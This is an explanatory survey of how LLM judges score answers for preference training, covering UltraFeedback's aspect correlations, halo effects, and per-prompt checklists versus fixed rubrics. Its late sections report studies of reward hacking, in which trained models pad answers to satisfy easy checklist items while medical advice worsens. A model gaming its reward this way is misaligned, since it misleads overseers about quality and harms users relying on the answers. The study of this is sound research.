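Many users would struggle to say whether they want answers that score 4 or 5 for honesty. *Few-Shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2024) infers what a person wants from a small number of their choices between answers. A network turns those choices into a summary of the person's preferences, which adjusts the reward model or the language model. UltraFeedback's aspect scores are useful for testing this method because they can simulate users with different priorities, such as one who always prefers the more honest answer and one who always prefers the more helpful one.

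Ordinary training would fail on such a mixed group. If half the users choose A and half choose B, the Bradley-Terry formula fits the data best when the two answers get equal rewards, even though every user prefers one of them.

A few choices can be enough to tell the users apart. Suppose an honesty-minded user picks the more honest answer 90% of the time, and a helpfulness-minded user picks the more helpful one 90% of the time. If a new user chooses a more honest answer over a more helpful one, that choice is nine times as likely from an honesty-minded user as from a helpfulness-minded one. After three such choices, the odds are 729 to 1 that the user is honesty-minded, if both kinds of user are equally common.

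This works only for pairs like A and B, where honesty and helpfulness favour different answers. If one answer is better on both, the two kinds of user will usually choose it, so their priorities can't be inferred from the choice. Target scores have the same limitation, because a model can't learn to trade honesty against helpfulness from answers whose scores always rise and fall together.

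## Whether the four scores measure four things

The four aspect scores mostly rise and fall together, but they differ often enough to change which answer wins. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues reported correlations of about 0.7 between the aspects and concluded that a judge can safely score one aspect instead of four. Their accuracy tests cast some doubt on this, because on certain tasks scores for one aspect identify the better answer far more often than scores for another. It is also unclear how much of the correlation comes from a halo effect and how much from answers being good or bad in several ways at once.

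### The Apertus correlation test

Xu and colleagues used the 60,829 fully scored UltraFeedback prompts, each with 30 answers that Qwen3-235B had rated on all four aspects.

A plain correlation across all these answers would exaggerate how closely the aspects agree, because a hard prompt lowers all four scores and a strong model raises all four. In the pool of 24 models behind the Apertus training data, for example, the mean aspect score ranges from 1.60 for EuroLLM-1.7B to 4.69 for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. If a dataset mixes answers from those two models, any two aspects will correlate, even if they are unrelated among each model's own answers.

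To remove both effects, Xu and colleagues corrected every score before correlating them:

corrected score = score − prompt mean − model mean + grand mean

All three means are for the same aspect. The prompt mean covers all answers to that prompt, the model mean covers all answers from that model, and the grand mean covers all answers. Subtracting the prompt and model means removes the overall average twice, so the formula adds it back once.

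Suppose an answer gets 4 for truthfulness. The average truthfulness score is 4 overall, 3 for this prompt and 4.5 for this model. The prompt is a point harder than average and the model half a point better, so the expected score is 3.5. The corrected score is 4 − 3 − 4.5 + 4 = 0.5, the difference between the actual and expected scores.

Before the correction, the correlations ranged from 0.749 to 0.849. Afterwards they were about 0.1 lower.

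| Pair of aspects | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness and instruction following | 0.748 |
| Honesty and truthfulness | 0.745 |
| Helpfulness and honesty | 0.710 |
| Honesty and instruction following | 0.680 |
| Helpfulness and truthfulness | 0.644 |
| Instruction following and truthfulness | 0.641 |

The two highest correlations are between aspects whose rubrics overlap heavily. The scores therefore look a little more like two overlapping pairs than four separate measurements, although the differences are modest.

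Because of these results, Xu and colleagues had the judge score only helpfulness in their online DPO stage. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model, with 8 billion parameters, went through no other DPO stage, so all its DPO pairs came from helpfulness scores.

### What a correlation of 0.7 leaves out

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other can predict. For the corrected aspect scores, that share is between 41% and 56%. For example, the honesty scores can't predict about half of the variation in truthfulness scores, though some of that half will be noise.

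Preference training depends on which of two answers scores higher, so it is more useful to know how often two aspects would rank a pair in opposite orders. If the scores follow a bell curve, the answer depends only on their correlation, r:

share of pairs in opposite order = arccos(r)/π

This gives 0% when r is 1 and 50% when r is 0. For the corrected correlations it gives 23% to 28%, so two aspects would disagree on roughly one pair in four. These estimates are rough because real scores bunch up near 5.

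The same formula can estimate how many preference labels would flip if a developer replaced the mean aspect score with helpfulness alone. If all four aspects vary equally, the table above implies a correlation of 0.88 between helpfulness and the mean, and about 16% of labels would flip. Many of those flips would do no harm, because the answers are about equally good or the mean was wrong. But flips on that scale can matter for a single quality. When Geng and colleagues replaced their size-based labels with GPT-4o's, about one in five changed, which barely affected the average benchmark result but clearly raised the TruthfulQA score.

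A few terrible answers can also produce a high correlation between aspects. Suppose 5% of answers get a 1 on every aspect, and each of the others gets a 4 or a 5 at random on each aspect. The scores are unrelated among the good answers, yet the correlation across all answers is 0.71. Subtracting prompt and model means would not remove this effect if the bad answers were scattered across prompts and models.

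Most answers from recent large models score close to 5, so much of the variation comes from failures. These failures could plausibly explain most of the correlation between the scores. If they do, one aspect is enough to reject a bad answer, but not to choose between two good ones. Xu and colleagues could test this by repeating the analysis on answers with a mean score above 4.

### Single aspects on pairs with known answers

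Xu and colleagues also tested each aspect score on its own. They used three benchmarks in which one answer is known to be better and counted how often each score ranked that answer first.

| Benchmark | Helpfulness | Honesty | Instruction following | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 77.5 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| RM-Bench | 79.3 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 81.6 |
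| Average of the three | 77.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.8 |

The four scores are almost equally accurate on average, but the results for individual categories show that they make mistakes on different questions. Similar average accuracy alone is therefore not a good reason to use only one of them.

| Category | Helpfulness | Honesty | Instruction following | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, staying on topic | 87.5 | 79.2 | 86.9 | 76.2 |
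| RewardBench 2, factual accuracy | 80.4 | 83.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 |
| RewardBench 2, several right answers | 76.0 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 86.5 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 43.1 | 46.2 | 40.6 | 42.5 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 82.2 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 67.9 | 74.6 | 71.5 | 80.4 |

Truthfulness ratings are poor at detecting off-topic answers because the rubric gives full marks to an irrelevant answer that contains no false statements. Helpfulness and instruction following both penalise irrelevance, and both score more than ten points higher on this category.

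The RM-Bench results are more worrying for a judge that scores only helpfulness. The better answer has the more polished style in the easy pairs, while the worse answer has it in the hard pairs. Accuracy falls by 20.6 points for helpfulness between the easy and hard pairs, but by only 1.8 points for truthfulness. Style evidently influences the helpfulness score strongly and the truthfulness score very little. This may be partly because the helpfulness rubric rewards extensive, in-depth answers at its top two levels.

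The scores don't always do well at what they are named for. On precise instructions, the instruction-following score did worst of the four. But this category is small. The percentages match whole numbers out of 160 prompts, so the best and worst aspects differ by nine prompts.

The results have no column for the mean of the four aspect scores, which the single aspect would replace. If the aspects fail on different questions, the mean could be more accurate than any of them. Its accuracy could also fall between that of the best and worst aspects, with helpfulness scores offsetting more accurate truthfulness scores on the hard pairs.

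Melikidze and colleagues tested the same judge on RewardBench 2 with all four aspects, but their results cannot settle the question. The four aspects together did better than any single aspect here on factual questions and worse than every single aspect on maths and precise instructions. An average rarely does worse than all of its parts, so the two teams probably ran the test differently.

#### Why helpfulness

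Truthfulness had the best average across the three benchmarks, by 0.2 points. Xu and colleagues passed it over because it correlates least with the other aspects and so represents the full rubric least well. That is a reasonable way to pick one score out of four. But an aspect that correlates weakly with the others also contains the most information that they lack, so truthfulness is the most costly one to leave out. (Honesty correlates best with the others, at 0.712 on average compared with 0.701 for helpfulness.)

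For the online stage, they also switched the judge from Qwen3-235B, which needs four compute nodes, to Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one. With the new judge, the helpfulness score reached 80.9% on the hard RM-Bench pairs, up from 67.9%, which removes most of the problem with style. The new judge did somewhat worse on factual accuracy (77.9%, down from 80.4%) and on staying on topic (81.4%, down from 87.5%). The correlations between aspects come from the old judge, and a judge less affected by style might separate the aspects better or worse.

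Two models trained with labels that differ only in their source, one using helpfulness scores and the other the mean of all four scores, would settle the question. The appendix on judging aspects compares correlations and accuracies but not trained models. Comparing the online stage with the earlier offline stage, which used four aspects, would not help, because the judge, the answers and the training procedure also changed.

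### Correlated scores and correlated errors

The case for averaging several scores depends on how strongly their errors correlate, and the Apertus test measured the correlation between the scores themselves. These can be very different. Think of each score as the answer's real quality on that aspect plus an error, and suppose that real quality accounts for 80% of the variance and unrelated error for 20%. Then:

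correlation of scores = 0.8 × correlation of real qualities + 0.2 × correlation of errors

Two quite different situations produce the same result:

| | Real qualities | Errors | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Case B | 0.65 | 1 | 0.72 |

In case A, the four aspects are almost the same quality, but each score measures it with independent error, so averaging the four removes three-quarters of the error variance. In case B, all four scores contain the same error, so averaging removes none of it. But the aspects differ more than in case A, so the scores cover more of the answer's qualities.

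If the real qualities and the errors were both identical across aspects, the correlation would be 1, so a correlation of 0.7 means that at least one of them differs. Either difference gives a developer a reason to keep all four scores. The extra scores could still be worth little if they are much noisier than the one the developer would otherwise keep, or if the developer can reduce noise more cheaply in another way.

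Telling the cases apart requires reliable ratings of each aspect to compare with the judge's scores. UltraFeedback has none, because its human annotators judged only whole answers. Human ratings may also be an imperfect standard. In HelpSteer2, where people did the rating, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, higher than any in the Apertus test even before the correction. Each HelpSteer2 score is an average over several people, which reduces noise and so raises correlations, but the comparison does show that aspects can be strongly linked in human ratings too.

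Using a different judge for each aspect may not make the judges' errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the most confident mistakes that Jev, a classifier that chooses among fixed options without writing text, made on seven sets of graded ratings. Judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Some of these may not be real mistakes, since human raters can follow conventions that the rubric leaves out, but judges from different companies still seem to share many errors.

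### The halo effect in judges

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character correlated too closely to be believable, and he named this the halo effect. Language-model judges could have the same weakness.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, changed the judge's instructions in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. The judge had to state preferences on five criteria as well as an overall preference. The table shows how strongly each criterion correlated with the overall result, averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

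| Criterion | Correlation with the overall result |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden quantities that could explain many correlated scores. In one such analysis, correctness, completeness and style all belonged to a single "quality" factor. Three factors explained about 65% of the variance.

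These correlations overstate the halo effect because they compare whole models. Each model has one result per criterion, averaged over 500 questions, and better models tend to be better at most things. Xu and colleagues removed the same effect by subtracting the model mean. The judges also clearly treated conciseness as separate.

A second experiment doesn't have this problem. Feuer and colleagues damaged a strong model's answers in several ways and measured how much the model's overall score fell. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96% and compressing them lowered it by 63%. The judge's criteria included correctness, but the judge gave it little weight in the overall score. This supports scoring truthfulness separately and weighting the scores arithmetically, provided that the truthfulness score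 does fall when a fact is wrong.

A judge's overall score may not follow consistently from its own criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) fits a formula that predicts a judge's overall verdict from its scores on the criteria, then measures how much the formula fails to explain. For four judges on the same benchmark, this unexplained part tended to be much larger than the effect of reformatting the answers. Averaging over hundreds of questions hides the inconsistencies, so style can predict a model's average result almost perfectly even when individual verdicts are hard to explain.

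Other researchers have reported similar problems. Hu and colleagues (2024) studied judges that confuse one criterion with another, and Feuer and colleagues (2025) studied criteria whose scores are strongly correlated.

#### Judges compared with trained essay raters

A halo effect in LLM judges does not show that they have a stronger one than people do. Sunkavalli (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges as Raters* with methods that exam boards use to check human markers, and registered the hypotheses before collecting data. Twelve LLM judges graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scoring five competencies in one response.

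A statistical model then predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the part of the score that these three don't explain. If a judge who scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar usually also scores it higher than predicted on argument, the residuals correlate. The average of these correlations measures halo. This method removes the general quality of each essay, but the Apertus correction doesn't remove the general quality of each answer, so the halo values are naturally lower than the Apertus correlations.

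In Sunkavalli's registered comparison, the judges showed more halo than trained human raters. Their average exceeded the humans' by 0.116, just above the required 0.10. But the humans had rated different essays, in English, on different qualities. When Sunkavalli had the judges grade the same English essays on the same qualities, they showed less halo than the humans.

| Comparison | Judges | Trained human raters |
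|---|---|---|
| Registered: different essays and languages | 0.26 on average | 0.15 on average |
| Same essays, first set | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, second set | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On each set, one of the two human raters showed at least as much halo as every judge. Sunkavalli still calls the question unresolved, with good reason. The English human raters' halo figures were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, but rose to between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the judges, even though the human ratings were the same.

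One likely explanation is that the model estimates how good an essay is from all its raters together. With 11 judges and two people, that estimate mostly reflects the judges' views. If a person likes an essay more than the judges do, their scores will exceed the prediction on every quality, which looks like a halo. So the matched comparison may be unfair to the human raters, just as the original one may have been unfair to the judges.

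#### Judges compared with experts and crowd workers

The public dataset SummEval allows a different comparison, because two groups of people rated its 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In November 2026, Haldar, Cho and colleagues, in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate the same summaries with a separate prompt for each criterion.

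They then treated each rater's scores on two criteria as if two raters had given them, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets. A high value means the rater hardly distinguishes the criteria.

| Rater | Average alpha between criteria | Average size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

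The crowd workers came close to giving each summary one general rating, repeated for all four criteria. Both judges distinguished between the criteria about as much as the experts did.

However, they did not separate the criteria in the same way. The experts' scores for consistency and fluency agreed fairly well (0.43), while Gemma's disagreed (−0.42). Gemma's closest pair was coherence and fluency (0.53), for which the experts' scores disagreed slightly (−0.17). A judge can therefore give scores that look distinct without measuring what the experts mean by each criterion. On fluency, both judges agreed with the experts less than expected by chance.

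Alpha is also an awkward measure for this purpose, because it falls when two sets of scores have different averages, even if they rise and fall together. Gemma rated the fluency of summaries much more harshly than the experts did, which gave an alpha of −0.38, although its ranking of the summaries had a modest positive correlation with theirs. Some of the low values between criteria may mean only that a rater scores one criterion more strictly than another. A low alpha here is therefore compatible with a correlation of 0.7 in the Apertus test.

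Haldar and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to break each judge's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each criterion, they picked the few dozen features most clearly associated with high or low expert ratings. When they repeated the selection on two halves of the data, the two sets of features for the same criterion overlapped by 0.86 in Gemma and 0.83 in Qwen, where 1 is complete overlap. The sets for two different criteria overlapped by 0.62 in Gemma and 0.40 in Qwen.

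This suggests that the judges process the criteria differently. But the researchers chose the features by comparing them with the experts' ratings, which differ between criteria. Some of the separation may therefore come from the experts rather than the judges.

The judges' scores lose information. A simple statistical model trained on the selected features predicted the experts' ratings better than the judge's score did in seven of eight cases. On fluency, agreement with the experts rose from −0.42 to 0.56 for Gemma and from −0.11 to 0.60 for Qwen. The comparison favours the statistical model because it was trained on expert ratings and the judges were not. When the researchers used the same kind of training to adjust the judges' scores, the scores improved but still did worse than the model. Aspect scores may therefore look redundant even when the judge can distinguish the aspects, because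 the scores don't reflect the difference well.

### One criterion per request

Asking about each criterion in a separate request should reduce the halo effect, and Sunkavalli found that it does. Six cheaper judges graded essays with all the criteria in one request and then with a separate request for each. The median halo measure was 0.31 with combined requests and 0.16 with separate ones, and it fell for five of the six judges. This test was not part of the registered plan, so it needs repeating.

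A lower halo makes the average of the four scores more reliable. If the halo measure fairly estimates how strongly a judge's errors correlate, the average's error variance works out to 48% of a single score's at a halo of 0.31 and 37% at 0.16. These figures are probably optimistic, because the measure misses mistakes that all the judges share.

Rating each criterion in a separate request does not seem to make the individual scores more accurate. In September 2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three judges on nine sets of human-rated material, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. Each judge rated every set both ways, with one request per criterion and with the whole rubric in a single request, for a total of 27 comparisons.

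| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Whole rubric clearly more accurate | 2 |
| One criterion per request clearly more accurate | 2 |
| Accuracy within five points | 16 |
| Inconclusive | 7 |

After the study's main correction for the number of comparisons, only the two wins for the whole rubric remained significant. Both were on the learners' essays, where the OpenAI judge gained 5.9 points and the Google judge 6.1. These gains may have little to do with telling the criteria apart. All three judges gave the essays much lower scores than people did, and the OpenAI and Google judges' scores rose when they were given the whole rubric. The OpenAI judge's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

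HelpSteer2 is the set most like UltraFeedback, because it consists of assistant replies rated on similar qualities. On this set, the Google judge was 4.5 points more accurate with separate requests, and the OpenAI judge was equally accurate both ways. The DeepSeek judge was 2.5 points less accurate with separate requests, but chance could explain that difference.

The way of asking changed the scores. The OpenAI judge gave a different verdict in 24.3% of cases when it read the whole rubric, compared with 13.8% when it answered a sample of the same requests again. Across all nine sets, its verdicts were 1.5 points more accurate with the whole rubric. When the essays are excluded, they were 0.5 points less accurate, a difference that chance could explain. Separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much for the OpenAI and Google judges, although there were 4.9 times as many requests.

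These results are compatible with a smaller halo effect. A judge can stop carrying its general impression from one criterion to the next without rating any single criterion more accurately, in which case the benefit would appear only in the average score. The study measured accuracy on each criterion separately, but a preference label usually depends on the average.

UltraFeedback and Apertus 1.5 already use a separate request for each aspect, so the correlations that Xu and colleagues found can't come from one score influencing the next within the same response. They must come from real links between the qualities, overlap between the rubrics, or a general impression that the judge forms afresh each time it reads the answer.

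## Fixed aspects compared with criteria written for each prompt

UltraFeedback uses the same four aspects for every prompt. A developer can instead have a model write a checklist for each prompt, score every item and combine the results. Models trained on checklists follow detailed instructions better than models trained on UltraFeedback-style scores. The difference is much smaller on general requests. A model can also learn to satisfy a checklist while its answers get worse.

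### One email, two ways to judge it

Suppose a user asks for an email of at most 100 words that apologises to a customer for a late order and doesn't mention money. The judge rates each answer on the four fixed aspects (instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness), using the same rubrics as for any other prompt. None of the rubrics mentions late orders or money, so the judge has to work out what this request requires.

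A checklist for the same request might contain four yes-or-no questions, weighted by importance:

| Checklist item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Does the email apologise for the late order? | 100 |
| Is it 100 words or fewer? | 100 |
| Does it avoid mentioning money, including refunds and discounts? | 100 |
| Is the tone polite and professional? | 50 |

The checklist score is the total weight of the items that the email passes, divided by the total weight of all the items.

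Email A is warm and detailed, but it has 130 words and offers a discount. Email B is plain, has 80 words and breaks no rules. A passes only the first and last items and scores 150/350, or 43%, while B scores 100%. On the four aspects, a judge might give A 4, 5, 5 and 4 if it overlooks the length and treats the discount as a minor deviation. It might give B 5, 5, 5 and 3, with the 3 for helpfulness because that rubric's top scores require extensive answers, and both emails would then average 4.5.

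Truthfulness and honesty make up half of that mean, but they hardly distinguish two emails with so few factual claims. Most of the checklist's weight is on what the user asked for, and a program can count the words exactly.

Fixed aspects work better than criteria written for each prompt when comparing answers to different prompts. A truthfulness score of 2 indicates a problem in either an email or a history essay, so a developer can use that score to filter a whole dataset. Passing 80% of a checklist may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another, though this doesn't matter for preference pairs, because both answers respond to the same prompt.

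### A direct test against UltraFeedback-style scores

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared the two approaches using 130,000 requests from real chatbot users. Their method has five steps:

1. Four small Qwen models answer each request, which produces answers of varying quality.
2. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model lists the ways an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100.
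3. The model to be trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two answers to each request.
4. The 72-billion-parameter model scores both answers on each item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts. If a program can check the item exactly, its verdict counts for half of the item's score.
5. The answer with the higher weighted average becomes the chosen one, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO. Only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item go into training.

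One baseline used the same judge to rate answers from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four aspects and averaged the scores. Another used the judge's overall score from 0 to 100, again averaged over 25 attempts.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | Overall score | Mean aspect score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (rules a program can check) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (detailed requests) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
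| FollowBench (share of constraints met) | 82.6 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 84.4 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests, adjusted for length) | 36.2 | 33.4 | 38.7 | 37.1 |

The checklist did better than the mean aspect score on all three tests of following detailed instructions, by 3.6 to 4.1 points. Training on aspect scores made the model worse on two of those tests. On general requests, each method scored higher on one benchmark, by less than two points.

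Besides being specific to the prompt, checklists had the advantages of far more judging and of programs that checked some of the items. Neither advantage seems to explain the whole gain. With 5 judging attempts per item instead of 25, the results on IFEval and InFoBench were about as good. On a FollowBench measure that requires an answer to meet every constraint, the checklist raised the score from 71.4 to 75.3 with programs and to 73.8 without them.

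The two baselines are also the closest available comparison between aspect scores and a repeated overall score. Four aspect scores beat 25 overall scores by 1.8 to 5.3 points on InFoBench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and did slightly worse on the other two benchmarks. This is some of the best evidence that splitting a judgement into aspects does more than reduce random error, but the scales and prompts also differed, and the researchers report only one result for each method.

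Judging answers against checklists takes a lot of compute. It took about four days on eight H100 processors, while each DPO run took about three hours. Checklists can also miss anything the request doesn't state. On RewardBench's safety pairs, the checklist score picked the better answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 90.5% for ArmoRM.

### Fixed and specific criteria in reinforcement learning

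Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used checklists as rewards in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The data has about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis. An essential criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. A judge can check that without any medical knowledge, but it would have to know the right dose to check whether an answer "contains correct information".

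Compared with a direct score from 1 to 10, the best version of Gunjal and colleagues' method achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test with criteria written by doctors, and 7% on difficult science questions. They also tried four fixed criteria for every prompt: correctness, completeness, conciseness and helpfulness. This version, the closest to UltraFeedback, did worse than criteria written for each prompt. They conclude that generic criteria miss what each prompt requires.

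But their specific criteria came from reference answers, so the judge also received information about the correct answer. A smaller test on HealthBench separates the two advantages:

| Reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| direct score | 23.9 |
| direct score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| specific criteria, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| specific criteria, written with a reference answer | 35.9 |
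| specific criteria, written by people | 34.8 |

About two-thirds of the 12-point gain remained when the criteria were written without a reference answer. HealthBench also scores answers with specific criteria, so it probably favours models trained with such criteria.

The difference was smaller in a comparison that changed only the reward. In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 100,000 questions generated from web documents. The reward was based on either one overall score, a fixed list of criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, or weighted criteria written for each question.

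| Benchmark | Overall score | Fixed criteria | Specific criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 34.2 | 45.7 | 54.9 |
| HealthBench | 44.4 | 46.0 | 41.5 |
| WritingBench | 38.8 | 39.2 | 38.2 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 49.5 | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| Average without IFEval | 52.1 | 52.8 | 52.3 |

The lead for specific criteria comes entirely from IFEval, where each prompt has its own rules on length, format or keywords. Without IFEval, the fixed criteria were half a point ahead, and all three rewards were within 0.8 points of each other. Gaps that small mean little with one small model and one result per reward. The IFEval gap is much larger and agrees with the DPO results. A fixed list is evidently a poor way to teach a model to follow rules that change from prompt to prompt, but it may be good enough for writing or general advice.

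### Writing criteria that help

A judge can be less accurate with poor criteria than with none. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a difficult test for judges. GPT-4o picked the better answer in 55.6% of pairs with no criteria, 42.9% with criteria it had written from the prompt alone, and 66.8% when it had seen eight sample answers before writing the criteria. Checklists written from the prompt alone also fell short in training. Viswanathan and colleagues found that they helped on InFoBench but not on IFEval or on the share of FollowBench constraints met.

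Sample answers help because they show where answers differ. If all eight emails apologise, a criterion about apologising can't distinguish between them. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* therefore splits any criterion that more than two of the eight answers meet. "Apologises well" might become "names the delay" and "accepts responsibility". The method then drops near-duplicates and criteria that favour a weak model's answer over a strong model's. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, when the average list has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

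The weights that correct for overlap between criteria come from Σ, the table of variances and covariances of the criteria's scores:

weights = Σ^(−1/2) × (1, 1, …, 1)

If three criteria have equal variance, and the first two have a correlation of 0.9 while the third is unrelated to both, the weights are 0.73, 0.73 and 1. The overlapping pair then counts for 1.45 in total instead of 2. Weighting criteria this way raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 73.3%, though the test used only 350 pairs, so the difference could be luck. A gain from 71.2% to 73.7% on a set of about 10,000 human preferences is more convincing.

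The same weighting would change little for UltraFeedback's four aspects. In the Apertus test, every pair of aspects overlaps about equally, so the formula would give them nearly equal weights.

Plausible criteria can still miss what experts value. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that specific criteria written by people help judges more than coarse ones, but that models without examples tend to write generic and incomplete criteria. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tested whether meeting a model's criteria also helps answers meet experts' criteria, by revising answers until they passed criteria written by Qwen3.8-27B. The revisions did not improve scores on the experts' criteria, even though scores on the two sets were moderately correlated. A correlation between two sets of criteria therefore doesn't show that revising an answer to meet one will improve its score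 on the other.

### How a model exploits a checklist

During training, a model can learn which items on a checklist are easiest to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this with medical questions and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, tracking two scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, which resemble the training reward. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors agreed on and the training never used, such as whether an urgent referral is clear.

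The usual reward, a weighted sum of the items, raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the model trained on this reward wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

The reason was visible before training. When the researchers edited answers to mention an extra relevant item without discussing it, the reward rose by 7.3 points. When they deleted the most important advice, it fell by only 0.9. A model can therefore make up for a missing referral with a few easy additions. They then kept the criteria word for word and changed how the reward combined them:

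| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| none (the model before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| groups of items that count only if all pass | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| one score from a judge that reads the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Length was not the main cause of the drop in appropriateness, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. Changing the weighted sum recovered up to about 40% of the loss, but every trained model remained well below its starting point. Results were worst in medicine, while in creative and practical writing, training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

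The last row of the table weakens the case for separate scores. The judge considered every criterion but gave a single score, and this worked much better than scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores. The best version of *Rubrics as Rewards* also worked this way. In both studies, written criteria helped more than adding up separate scores did. Li, Liu and colleagues found the opposite in *DnA-Eval*, where combining aspect scores with a calculator worked better than having the judge combine them. But they tested judgements of finished answers, so no model was learning to exploit the sum.

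UltraFeedback's plain mean has the same weakness in principle, but it averages only four broad scores, so a model has fewer easy points to gain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did not train a model on fixed aspects, so it is unclear which approach is easier to exploit.

A better judge only partly solves the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that stronger judges gave the model less undeserved credit. But when the criteria left out important faults, judges preferred the trained model if they used the criteria and the original model if they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

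### Using both

A fixed list can check accuracy and relevance for every prompt, so several methods now add general criteria to the specific ones. Viswanathan and colleagues added one item to every checklist after early models learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The item requires the answer to address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material and suit the context. For the apology email, a general truthfulness check would catch a wrong order number even if the checklist didn't mention order numbers.

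*Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses two general criteria, factual correctness and whether the content is necessary, to measure precision. It combines precision with checklist coverage through the F1 score, which is twice the product of two numbers divided by their sum. An answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.3 gets 0.45, compared with 0.6 for a plain average, so padding an answer to cover more items is rewarded less.

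Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much each part of a combined reward contributes in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. The general part of the reward is a single overall score from 0 to 10. The middle column gives results on RewardBench 2, and the last gives a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three benchmarks after training.

| Reward | Picking the best answer | After training |
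|---|---|---|
| specific criteria | 77.0 | 47.2 |
| specific criteria and overall score | 84.7 | 47.8 |
| both, plus programs that check exact rules | 85.1 | 49.9 |

The overall score alone reached 80.0 on RewardBench 2, so the combination did better than either part alone. Some of that gain may come from fewer ties. In training, adding the overall score brought only 0.6 points, and adding the programs brought another 2.1. For a request like the email, a program that counts words may therefore help more than another score from the judge.

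A developer can also save the checklists for difficult cases. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had eight judges evaluate each case ten times without a checklist, then used a checklist only where the verdicts were inconsistent. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when the judges compared two answers, but in none when they scored single answers, as with UltraFeedback's critique prompt.
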